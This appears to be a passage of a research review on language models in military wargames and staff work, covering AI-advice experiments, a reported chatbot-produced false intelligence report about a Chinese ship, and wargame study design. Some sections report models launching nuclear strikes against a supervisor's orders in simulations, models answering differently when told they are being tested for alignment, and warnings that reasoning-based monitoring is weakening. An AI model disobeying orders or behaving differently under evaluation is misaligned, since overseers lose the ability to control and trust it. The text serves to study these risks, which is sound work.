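Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University came closer to the right comparison in "Bolts from the blue", which his department, the Wilder School, summarises. He ran two large simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, AI as a decision-support tool, or AI with the authority to make decisions itself. When the AI had authority in several areas, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much more as people do in an ordinary crisis.

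In a research note on a related experiment, Whyte (2025) reports that American national security decision-makers became wary of overstepping and reluctant to be assertive when they encountered AI tools. The VCU Wilder School describes a simulation Whyte ran in which almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from four countries responded to foreign government interference.

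Whyte's results suggest that people become cautious when they are unsure who is in control, and that an AI adviser may not have this effect. But hesitating does not necessarily de-escalate a crisis, since a team that waits for more intelligence may avoid a rash strike or may let an offer of talks expire. Managing foreign interference at home is also very different from deciding whether to fire on another country's ships.

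### *Algorithmic Stability* and what its players knew

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games, played in early 2023, that can be mistaken for tests of AI advice. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, led Green State, which had to defend a small ally against Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. Unknown to the players, Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent each round.

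The players received no advice from an AI. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups in separate rooms and varied only the intelligence each group received about Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its national security system. The other knew that Purple had such AI, but not what it could do or how Purple used it.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military force and economics. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds or severity of the responses they chose. In the second round, Purple struck bases in the allied state and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, radars, airfields and ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in these two rounds, and did not differ significantly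 in which parts of Purple's command network they wanted to attack.

They did differ significantly in how they responded to the third-round attack. Players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes and hoped to leave a way out. Those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional response, which they described as escalating in order to de-escalate. This is plausible, since people may hit harder when they can't tell how an enemy makes decisions. However, it was the only significant result among about six comparisons. If the treatment had no effect at all, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time:

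$$1-0.95^6\approx0.26$$

The true risk of a false positive was probably higher, because the players in each room discussed the crisis together. One persuasive player could have swayed everyone in the room towards a stronger response. With two games and two rooms in each, the experiment had closer to four independent observations than 29.

For the same reason, the lack of other differences is weak evidence that there were none. In the first round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of response ten times, compared with four times for the others. They chose mid-level responses 14 times, compared with 23 for the others. CSIS suggests that players who knew about the AI trusted Purple's systems to notice faint signals, while the others were probing to find out what Purple could do. This explanation would be worth testing in a larger experiment, but with so few rooms, the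 difference could easily be due to who happened to be in them.

CSIS goes further and treats the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The games could not test that view because Purple had AI in both conditions. Testing it would have required a group facing a rival without AI. CSIS acknowledges that the sample was small and that future games should cover more levels of AI capability, including no AI.

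### Live language models and human teams

No published wargame appears to have randomly assigned some human teams a live language model as an adviser and measured whether they escalated more than the other teams. In the few exercises that have put people and a live model in the same crisis, the model has had a role other than adviser.

In the Arctic game with NATO attachés, for example, ChatGPT played Russia, and Wolfe reports that it affected the human team's discussions. When it invented a legal justification for Russia's drilling platform, the attachés argued over how to answer a claim that sounded plausible but had no real basis. When it followed a NATO move with a complaint to the United Nations and staged media footage, some wanted to keep up the pressure and others urged restraint. Some also felt constantly pressured by the speed of its replies.

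So text from a language model can divide experienced officers over whether to escalate, though a good human opponent might have divided them just as much. The organisers stated that they were not evaluating NATO's decisions. People expect an enemy to mislead them, so a staff would treat the same text differently if it came from its own adviser.

In *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, Harper (2026) reported in October that US service members were due to face an AI-controlled adversary in a tournament. The games involve drone swarms and carrier groups. Players also get a language model, but as part of a tool for reviewing a game afterwards, so it cannot advise them during a crisis.

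The best recent experiment with live advice comes from outside defence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had a final sample of 572 people, including those who served as human advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 of real money and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody, and everyone knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed how much they gave.

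This result is a reason not to assume that people do what a persuasive model suggests. It also shows why researchers should measure decisions as well as asking people which adviser they liked. But people may have firm views on how much to give to charity, while a staff officer consults a model because the situation is unclear. The design may also have made the advice less effective, because participants in the two advice groups stated a preference before the conversation and may have wanted to stick to it. Staff officers who ask a model before forming a view would have no earlier preference to stick to.

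Rautenbach has called for wargames that vary whether players have AI decision support, and notes that much of what people believe about the dangers of such support rests on theory and historical analogy. He worries that it could shorten the time for decisions and erode officers' own skills. Both effects would take longer to appear than a survey lasts. An officer who carefully checks a model's first ten recommendations may stop checking after the hundredth, especially if all have been good.

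Nearly all the experiments on reliance tested people who decided alone, whereas a staff works as a group. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a workshop on a Taiwan crisis at which experts considered how a hypothetical AI assistant might affect a national security meeting. They thought it could improve a decision by adding courses of action, but slow the discussion. They also feared that it could encourage groupthink if people were too confident in it, and one expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A junior analyst who would argue with a colleague might not argue with an adviser of that standing. If so, adoption rates measured on individuals could understate how often a staff would follow AI advice. They could equally overstate it, since one officer who questions the advice can prompt the rest to look at it again.

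## Language models in military use and what the games say about them

Armed forces gave their staffs language models without waiting for experiments on AI advice. Public information about how the staffs use them is patchy, because much of the work is secret and officials and journalists use "AI" for everything from a chatbot to software that spots vehicles in satellite images. Still, the public evidence points more to reading, summarising and drafting than to running a country, which is what models do in most crisis games.

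### Confirmed and reported uses

Official statements confirm that the US military and NATO want AI in everyday staff work. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released an AI Acceleration Strategy and promised in a speech to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to a CNN story excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). His department also gives its personnel generative AI tools through a platform called GenAI.mil. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Headquarters had used Maven in exercises to improve their picture of events and their decision cycle. But Maven combines many kinds of data and software, so its adoption doesn't show how much officers rely on a language model. The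 US Army War College is one of the few institutions that have described what they use models for, which is to adjudicate seminar games as part of teaching.

CNN describes officials across the US military and intelligence agencies pushing to use AI to analyse raw intelligence, select targets, and manage budgets and supplies. Payne lists logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support as existing military uses. The headline of Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) adds that the agencies still thought people should treat it like a "crazy, drunk friend". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that one of those targets was a school. These sources don't establish how much of the work language models did.

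The use closest to a crisis game is option generation, in which a model drafts the alternative plans that a staff puts to its commander. The clearest public evidence of this use concerns research prototypes such as COA-GPT, which *WARBENCH* (2026) describes as using GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, to write courses of action quickly. Developers mostly judge such systems by tactical success, and *WARBENCH* warns that a system optimised for enemy casualties or captured ground could repeat the mistakes of attrition warfare. Payne's tournament had a similar incentive, because captured territory decided the winner. At least one commander is also interested in using generative AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) cites an October 2025 DefenseScoop article headlined "Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads". This evidence doesn't show that any staff asks a model for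 options during a real crisis.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the most serious known incident, which did not involve a recommendation from a model. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces made plans to intercept the ship.

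Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the mistaken intelligence report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent the report out.

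Shortly before the planned operation, officials checked the report more closely. They found that the analyst had prepared it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. The published accounts do not explain why officials took a closer look, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

All of this rests on anonymous sources. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, but only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and only two (one of them the same person) said that military aircraft were in the air. Ynet attributes both details to all four. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement of what China would have done. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations headquarters responded to CNN. The news agency AFP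 also asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, and got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Later coverage repeats CNN's reporting without confirming it, so the incident remains a reported but unconfirmed use of AI.

It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. An ordinary public chatbot seems unlikely if the system did draw on classified databases. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products.

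If the account is right, the failure was that a false claim passed up a chain of command. Model-only crisis games do not measure this. In almost all of them, the researcher writes a brief that is true within the game, then records whether the model chooses force. In the ship incident, people chose force, and preparing to stop a shipment of nuclear components might have been reasonable if the components had existed. A model that never recommended even a blockade in any wargame could have made the same mistake about the cargo.

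The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Distrust of AI restrained experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey, but it can't restrain people who don't know that AI was involved. In this case, officials apparently found out only when they investigated, and until then they had a document in a format they were used to trusting.

Intelligence services made errors like this long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. One incident in 2026 therefore doesn't show that chatbots have made false reports more common. Testing that would require knowing how many reports analysts write with and without AI, and how many of each are wrong.

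Commentators have mostly drawn a lesson about human oversight. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the model misled the military under direct human supervision. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) contrasts the incident with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's missile warning to be false and did not pass it on. However, people also caught the error about the ship, though very late. The analyst passed on a claim that somebody else later checked, so the incident is evidence that human review can fail at one point and work at another.

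In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That statement would not have covered the ship report, because nobody had given the chatbot any authority. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the consensus on launch authority but warns that it draws attention away from a less understood danger. AI used anywhere around nuclear command, including in conventional sensors and platforms, could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

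### From a game move to a deployed outcome

Some writers reason directly from games to military deployment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Rivera's study and later simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. It concludes that if armed forces deployed these models today, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement. The simulations support a weaker claim, that a model with control of weapons might disobey. But a model that only advises military staff has no weapons to launch, and whether its behaviour in a game would lead to harm depends on at least five things that may differ in practice: the version of the model, its instructions and data, its task, the people who review its work, and the institution they work in.

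A game's results describe the model version that played it. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies how the rules of a small survival game affect AI agents, says that its findings describe seven model snapshots and that newer versions may behave differently. The safety certificates it proposes therefore require recertification. Games are good for showing that a behaviour is possible in some version and for comparing versions under the same rules. They can't show that a military staff's model shares the behaviour unless researchers test that model, which outsiders often can't do. In the ship incident, for example, the public doesn't know which chatbot was involved.

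An organisation that deploys a model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. Games can show which instructions lead to escalation. League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons in the version that gave Red an explicit objective, and the president's priorities in the Taiwan game made GPT-3.5 more willing to fire. The language of the prompt may also affect escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether the cultural associations of a particular language can make models more restrained, and the rest of its title suggests asking in Japanese. The study is a real counterpart to the invented case of a bilingual staff that gets different advice in English and French.

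Researchers may know a trigger without knowing how often it appears in real prompts, which armed forces rarely publish. The data differ even more between games and real use. A game brief is usually a page or two of consistent prose, while the analyst's chatbot had a cargo manifest, open sources and intercepts, which may well have been incomplete or contradictory. A researcher who tests a model only on consistent briefs will learn little about how it handles incomplete or contradictory data.

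Changing the task can greatly change how a model behaves. GPT-5.2, for example, often reached the tactical nuclear level in Payne's tournament but almost never recommended nuclear use in the nuclear benchmark. Both tasks involved decisions about escalation, and they resemble each other more than either resembles summarising a manifest. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) proposes that deployers start with test questions that approximate the real use. In its example, a model helps decide how secret a new document should be when that document draws on classified ones, and the test checks whether the model might accidentally disclose secrets. An armed force that uses models mainly for paperwork would learn more from a test like this than from a wargame, although a wargame would still be informative about a model that drafts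 military options.

Human review determines how many of a model's errors are acted on, and a game without people can't measure this. Experiments on AI advice show that reviewers vary widely in how often they follow wrong advice. But those experiments gave people the time and the duty to judge each recommendation, which a working staff may lack. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a "moribund career field" that had withered over two decades, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If so, telling officers to check everything will help only if there are enough officers who know how to do it.

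An organisation's rules determine who sees a report, what label it carries, who must approve an operation and how quickly. *Institutional Red-Teaming* offers some evidence that the rules themselves affect behaviour. Three agents play a game in which the only possible loss is elimination. The researchers change only the rule that determines who suffers the consequences, so they can attribute any difference in the agents' behaviour to that rule. Games between models could test other rules in this way. But agents that can't communicate or form coalitions are a very crude model of a military headquarters, and the researchers say they kept the game simple on purpose.

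The uncertainty at each step multiplies. Suppose that a military produces 10,000 AI-assisted intelligence reports a year and that 1% contain a serious false claim. Suppose also that 5% of those survive every check, and that forces prepare to act on a tenth of the survivors. The expected number of incidents per year is

$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.05\times 0.10=0.5$$

or one every two years. If only 1% of the false claims survived the checks, there would be one every ten years. All of these figures are invented, and a game that records a model's choices as head of state supplies none of them. Multiplying averages is also too simple, because a report about nuclear components is likelier than most to provoke action and perhaps also likelier to get a second look.

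Developers have begun to estimate some failure rates directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this by simulating a model's deployment before its release. For civilian chatbots, a developer can draw on how people already use its products. Outside researchers have no such access to the questions a military staff asks, so for now such an estimate for military use would have to come from the armed forces or their contractors.

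### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, so even testing the right version with the right prompt and task could mislead researchers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models can sometimes distinguish prompts that resemble evaluations from those that resemble real use.

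A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, so researchers might look for evidence of a change in the reasoning text it writes as it works. People also use that text to monitor AI agents, often by having another model review it along with the agent's actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that report, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. If the reasoning text becomes less informative, researchers will find it harder to use it to tell whether a model took a wargame seriously.

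Chupilkin's own experiment is closer to crisis games. He asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war. Five features of the war could each be low or high, giving 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, then did the same with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

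With that sentence, average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for all 20 models, from a drop of 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average ended near zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also been by far the most consistent model in the nuclear benchmark. Evidently, even a model that answers a question consistently can change its answers a lot when the question is presented slightly differently.

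The sentence also changed what the models responded to. Because it squeezed the scores into a narrower range, Chupilkin compared the effects in standard deviations, a unit that adjusts for the spread of each model's scores:

| Feature, when high instead of low | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
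| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

With the sentence, the models gave less weight mainly to the probability of success and public support, but also to soldiers' deaths and cost. Their concern for civilians did not clearly increase, since that change could be due to chance. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the probability of success had the largest effect on only eight, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other 12. A researcher who looked only at the average would see safer models and miss that they were weighing the factors differently.

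Chupilkin says that this is not evidence of deception. It may not be evidence about test recognition either. Telling a model that it is being tested for "alignment with human values" also indicates what answer is wanted, so the sentence may work as an instruction to be humane. Elbaum and Panter cut their model's escalation score by more than half just by asking it for thoughts on de-escalation, with no mention of a test. Chupilkin acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". The version without the sentence is also artificial, because no real leader receives five forecasts each given as "low" or "high", so a model could recognise either version as a test.

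Games may understate or overstate how aggressive deployed models would be, depending on how the models interpret the scenario. A model may act more gently if it detects a test of its values, but if it recognises State Alpha and State Beta as players in a strategy game, it may launch missiles more readily than it would in real work. Rivera's team tried to prevent this second reaction by telling the models that their actions had real consequences, but nobody knows whether that stopped them from treating the scenario as a game. Until researchers can separate the two reactions, they should not adjust a game's escalation rate up or down to predict how deployed models would behave.

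### Stress tests and safety cases

Matlin would keep wargames that use language models out of planning, policy and crisis response until they have a safety case, and for now would use open-ended ones only as stress tests. He is especially worried about games in which a model both plays and adjudicates, since its language then determines what an actor attempts as well as what happens in the simulated world. He names five ways for such games to fail, and earlier games suggest what each might look like in practice:

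- **Decision laundering.** A staff that already wants to blockade a port could run a model game until it recommends a blockade, then cite the game as independent support.
- **Adjudication opacity.** GPT-3.5 summarised every day of Rivera's game for the players, and nobody can say exactly why it described events as it did.
- **Role collapse.** In the Taiwan game, one model wrote the parts of six officials who hardly ever disagreed, and teams of pacifists chose much the same actions as teams of sociopaths.
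- **Escalation-through-adjudication.** The umpire in Snow Globe added riots that no leader had ordered, and an umpire that kept adding such events could drive a crisis upwards even if every player was cautious.
- **Failure of strategic imagination.** No model in Payne's tournament ever offered a concession, not even a symbolic one.

The list covers failures of wargames, so it does not include the kind of error in the ship report. Decision laundering comes closest, because reformatting the chatbot's conclusion as an official report also gave it unwarranted authority.

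Matlin's distinction between a stress test and a safety case matches how AI developers use the terms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which deals with misuse of AI, treats a safety case as an argument backed by evidence and a stress test as an attack on that argument's assumptions. It recommends that testers work separately from the people who built the safeguards, to avoid shared blind spots. It also recommends giving testers extra advantages, because real attackers may put in more effort.

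A stress test can refute a claim of safety with one failure, but passing it proves much less. Suppose that a model identifies the cargo correctly in all of 1,000 test manifests. Its true error rate could still be about 0.3%, since

$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

At that rate, a military that produced 10,000 such reports a year would get about 30 wrong ones. Even that estimate assumes that the test manifests are as difficult as the real ones and that the model treats both the same way. Matlin's claim that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings therefore seems right.

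Payne gives the main reason to resist the rule, arguing that researchers could use simulations to examine whether a deterrence arrangement is stable or to stress-test an alliance's commitments, without the practical and ethical limits on experiments with people. But he says the simulations must be calibrated first, so his argument is more a plan for meeting Matlin's demand than an objection to it.

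A stronger reply is that human wargames have no safety case either. Rubel found no accepted criteria for deciding when a wargame is fatally flawed, yet armed forces have used them in planning for two centuries. Planners also rely on hunches, historical analogies and the views of the most forceful people in the meeting. If a model game would have reminded them to plan an evacuation, as GPT-4 did at George Mason University, withholding its results could make the plan worse.

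This reply works for ideas but not for predictions. Planners can judge a suggested evacuation on its merits, but a finding that the enemy backs down in 80% of runs is useful only if the model behaves like the enemy. Matlin's rule is too broad as a ban on using model games in planning, but about right for forecasts. Model games also make selective reporting easier. A staff could run hundreds in an afternoon and report only the convenient ones, whereas it can't easily repeat a human game with 200 participants until it gets the answer it wants. Even a staff that uses model games only for ideas should therefore keep a record of every run.

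## Study designs that would support stronger conclusions

Keeping a record of every run makes selective reporting harder, but the game must also be designed to answer the question. A study of why models escalate needs to change one part of the game at a time. A study of whether models can predict human leaders needs people to play the same games, and a study of AI advice needs human teams with and without it. All of these studies also need the right kind of sample, and with language models, running more games is rarely enough to get one.

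### More runs or more models

Running a biased model many times gives a precise but wrong answer. League and Dawson compare this to weighing the same steak a hundred times on a butcher's scale with a thumb on it.

Suppose that $M$ models each play a game $R$ times, and that researchers want the average escalation score of language models in general. Let $B$ be the variance between the models' true averages and $W$ the variance between runs of the same model. The variance of the estimated average is roughly

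$$\frac{B}{M}+\frac{W}{MR}$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term. If models differ by a standard deviation of 5 points, then $B=25$, and three models leave an error of at least $\sqrt{25/3}\approx2.9$ points however often they play. Here is what happens if runs of the same model also vary by a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Models | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
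| 3 | 20 | 60 | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.9 points |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 3.0 points |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 1.9 points |

Sixty runs spread over twelve models are almost as informative as 3,000 runs spread over three. However, adding a model takes more work than adding a run, because someone has to arrange access and test the prompts. If each new model takes as much work as $k$ runs, the best number of runs per model is $\sqrt{kW/B}$, where $W$ is the variance between runs of the same model and $B$ is the variance between models. In this example, that is 40 runs per model when $k=100$.

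In Chupilkin's experiment, the sentence about being tested lowered the average willingness to start a war by 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). He calculated the interval from the differences between his 20 models, rather than treating all 12,800 ratings as independent. The interval implies that the effect had a standard deviation of about 6 points across models. With only three models that varied this much, the margin of error would have been nearly 15 points, partly because three models are too few to estimate the variation well, so the experiment could not have ruled out an effect of zero.

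The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws from some population. Three versions of GPT probably provide less evidence than three unrelated models, and Chupilkin acknowledges that he chose even his 20 models deliberately, not at random.

Whether differences between models count as error depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, treats models as a sample if the claim is about capable models in general, but as fixed if it is about particular named ones. A staff that uses one model can therefore drop $B$ and needs only enough runs of that model, at least until the supplier replaces it. But it must still account for differences in wording, since its officers will phrase the same question in many ways. Researchers should spread the runs over many wordings for the same reason they spread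 them over many models.

A small pilot can estimate $B$ and $W$ for a particular game. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 11% to 34% of the variation in its scores came from repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt. It recommends publishing the variance components along with the averages. The shares could be very different in a crisis game.

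### A factorial experiment on the causes of escalation

League and Dawson propose three studies, in order of priority. In the first, they would look for the source of escalation, using one scenario and one model version that the developer can't change midway. Over a few hundred runs, they would vary whether players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether the game gives players a goal or lets them set one. Their game differed from Payne's in both respects, and they could not separate the effects of the two differences.

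Deadlines and adjudicators are also plausible causes, so a fuller experiment would cross four factors:

| Factor | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Players set their own aims | The brief tells one side to settle the dispute on its terms |
| Moves | Free text | Action menu |
| Deadline | No known end | Players know the last turn |
| Adjudicator | Fixed rules | A language model |

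Crossing the four factors gives $2^4=16$ versions of the game. If ten models each play every version ten times, there are 1,600 games, and every game helps to estimate all four effects. To find the effect of the goal, for example, researchers compare the 800 games with a goal to the 800 without one, and the other three factors are balanced across the two groups.

Suppose that about half the games escalate and that the effect of a goal varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error on the average effect would be about 5.4 points. Doubling the runs per model would reduce it only to 5.1, while doubling the number of models would reduce it to 3.8.

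Crossing the factors also shows whether the effect of one depends on another. For example, an explicit goal might matter only when time is running out. Researchers can test this by measuring the goal's effect in games with a deadline and subtracting its effect in games without one. Within a single model, the error on that difference is twice the error on a simple effect, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many games.

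League and Dawson would leave the comparison between models until their last study, because it needs the most computing power. It would be better to spread the first few hundred runs over several models. League and Dawson argue that if escalation results from the structure of the game, then the earlier studies measured the game and not the models. But both would matter if an explicit goal raised escalation by 60 points in one model and 5 in another, and an experiment on one model could not detect that difference. There is some reason to expect treatment effects to be more consistent across models than escalation rates are. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, each treatment changed the frequency of war in the same direction in all four models, although some models went to war far more often than others.

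None of this would test the theory Panda and Reddie favour, that escalation comes from the models' training text. To test it, researchers would have to train copies of an open model on different mixtures of strategic writing and have each copy play the same 16 versions.

Researchers need to score free-text orders and menu choices on the same escalation ladder. If the scorer rates prose orders as more escalatory than equivalent menu choices, menus will appear to reduce escalation. Researchers could avoid this by rewriting each menu choice as a prose order before scoring, so that the scorer can't tell which version of the game it came from.

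A language model can do most of the scoring if people check a random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the model's scores and people's. At that level, adding the model's scores to the human scores is about as good as having 1.5 times as many human scores.

The deadline should be a single added sentence in an otherwise identical brief, whereas Payne's games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

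Chupilkin recommends that researchers vary whether a model knows the purpose of an evaluation, as they would any other factor. Researchers should also count refusals as a separate outcome, because discarding them removes the most reluctant models from the average. When *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asked directly about nuclear use, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine models answered once the researchers presented the decision as a move in a board game, but that framing may well make a model more willing to launch.

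The same study also scripted the first nine rounds and had the model play only the tenth, so every model faced exactly the same situation. However, the model inherits decisions it might never have made. Here it started the round with its nuclear weapons already armed, against an enemy that had none, and launching them would win the game. Fixed histories are good for comparing single decisions, but measuring how often a model gets itself into such a position requires whole games.

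### Checking the adjudicator

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much an adjudicator can affect outcomes. He replayed 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the adjudicator turns those odds into a target, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the adjudicator.

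In his worked example, a player claims a 60% chance of success and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could set its own target, set it at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Epstein then had the same models rule on the same actions again. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

| Adjudicator | Adjusts the rulebook's result | Sets its own target |
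|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. Researchers who want stable rulings should therefore focus more on how much freedom the adjudicating model has than on which model it is.

The overall success rate doesn't show most of this instability. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the reversals went both ways, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Which actions succeed can matter a great deal in a crisis game. If a boarding party fails to stop a ship, for example, the next turn may begin with a very different choice.

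Some conclusions also depend on very few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings, about whether a new generation of AI agents resumed the previous generation's work, rested on 15 rulings across the nine games. It changed under four of the six alternative adjudicators, and changed again each time Epstein reran an adjudicator. A finding that rested on 190 rulings held in every game under all six adjudicators and changed in only one game when he reran them. He recommends counting the rulings behind each conclusion, which researchers can do from their existing logs.

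The models' answers gave no useful sign of their instability. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Disagreement within the panel also did not predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's.

No people ruled on these actions, so Epstein can't say which adjudicator was right. He also tested only one exercise, from a series his own project produced, and its scripted players could not react to a ruling. In a live game, one changed outcome could alter every later move, so the effect on the final result might be much larger.

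Another drawback of his rulebook for research on escalation is that it accepts the player's stated odds without checking them. If one model overstates its odds more than another, its attacks will succeed more often, and the crisis may worsen for that reason alone. The fixed rules in a factorial experiment should use odds that don't depend on what the player claims. In the versions where a language model adjudicates, it should rule twice on a sample of moves so that researchers know how much of the result is noise.

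### Matched games with a margin set in advance

To find out whether models can predict people, researchers still need to run matched comparisons of the two and decide before the first game how large a gap between their choices is acceptable. That limit depends on how the results will be used. A planner who wants to know whether experts would prefer sanctions or a blockade might accept a gap of 15 percentage points, but that limit would be useless for predicting nuclear use, which experts might choose in fewer than 10% of games.

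Suppose that the model really does match the experts and that researchers can run it as often as they like. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this with a margin of $\delta$, using the usual equivalence test, they need about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

expert teams, where $p$ is the share of teams that choose the action. For an action that half the teams choose:

| Margin | Expert teams needed |
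|---|---|
| 20 points | 54 |
| 15 points | 95 |
| 10 points | 214 |
| 5 points | 856 |

Using a ten-point margin would require about as many teams as there were players in the Taiwan game by Lamparth and colleagues. Showing that a treatment has the same effect on models and experts, within the same margin, would require four times as many teams. Testing whether a strong treatment moves people and models in the same direction is more realistic, but reliably detecting a 20-point effect on people still takes nearly 200 teams.

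Studies should include some treatments that experts are likely to ignore, because a model that reacts to everything will look accurate if researchers test only things that people react to. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 156 published experiments with language models. The models matched the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Researchers should also judge a model's response by its size rather than its statistical significance, because almost any difference becomes significant after enough runs.

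The scenarios should be new to the models. A model trained on accounts of a game can repeat what its players did, and the largest developers don't publish their training data. Hullman and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to use a model in place of people must either choose one with documented training data or study material known to be newer than that data. For a wargame, the second option means writing the scenario after the model's cut-off date and keeping it off the internet until the model has played.

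Even a new scenario may resemble a famous one. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Their second proposed study would start from an exact historical situation and change it step by step to find when a model stops reproducing the historical course of events. This would also help researchers who want to test models against past crises.

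### Correcting model predictions with human games

A model can make a human study more precise even if it doesn't match people. Suppose researchers write 1,000 versions of the Brell crisis, varying the forces, the provocation and the treaty terms. They pick 48 at random, and a different team of experts plays each one. A model plays all 1,000.

The experts fire on the blockade in 30% of their games. The model fires in 62% of those same 48 versions and in 60% of the other 952. The researchers start with the model's average over the larger set and add the mean gap between the experts and the model in the matched games:

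$$60\%+(30\%-62\%)=28\%$$

The model's general aggressiveness affects both of its averages, so it cancels out. The remaining difference is weak evidence that the 48 versions were slightly more provocative than the rest, so the estimate drops from 30% to 28%.

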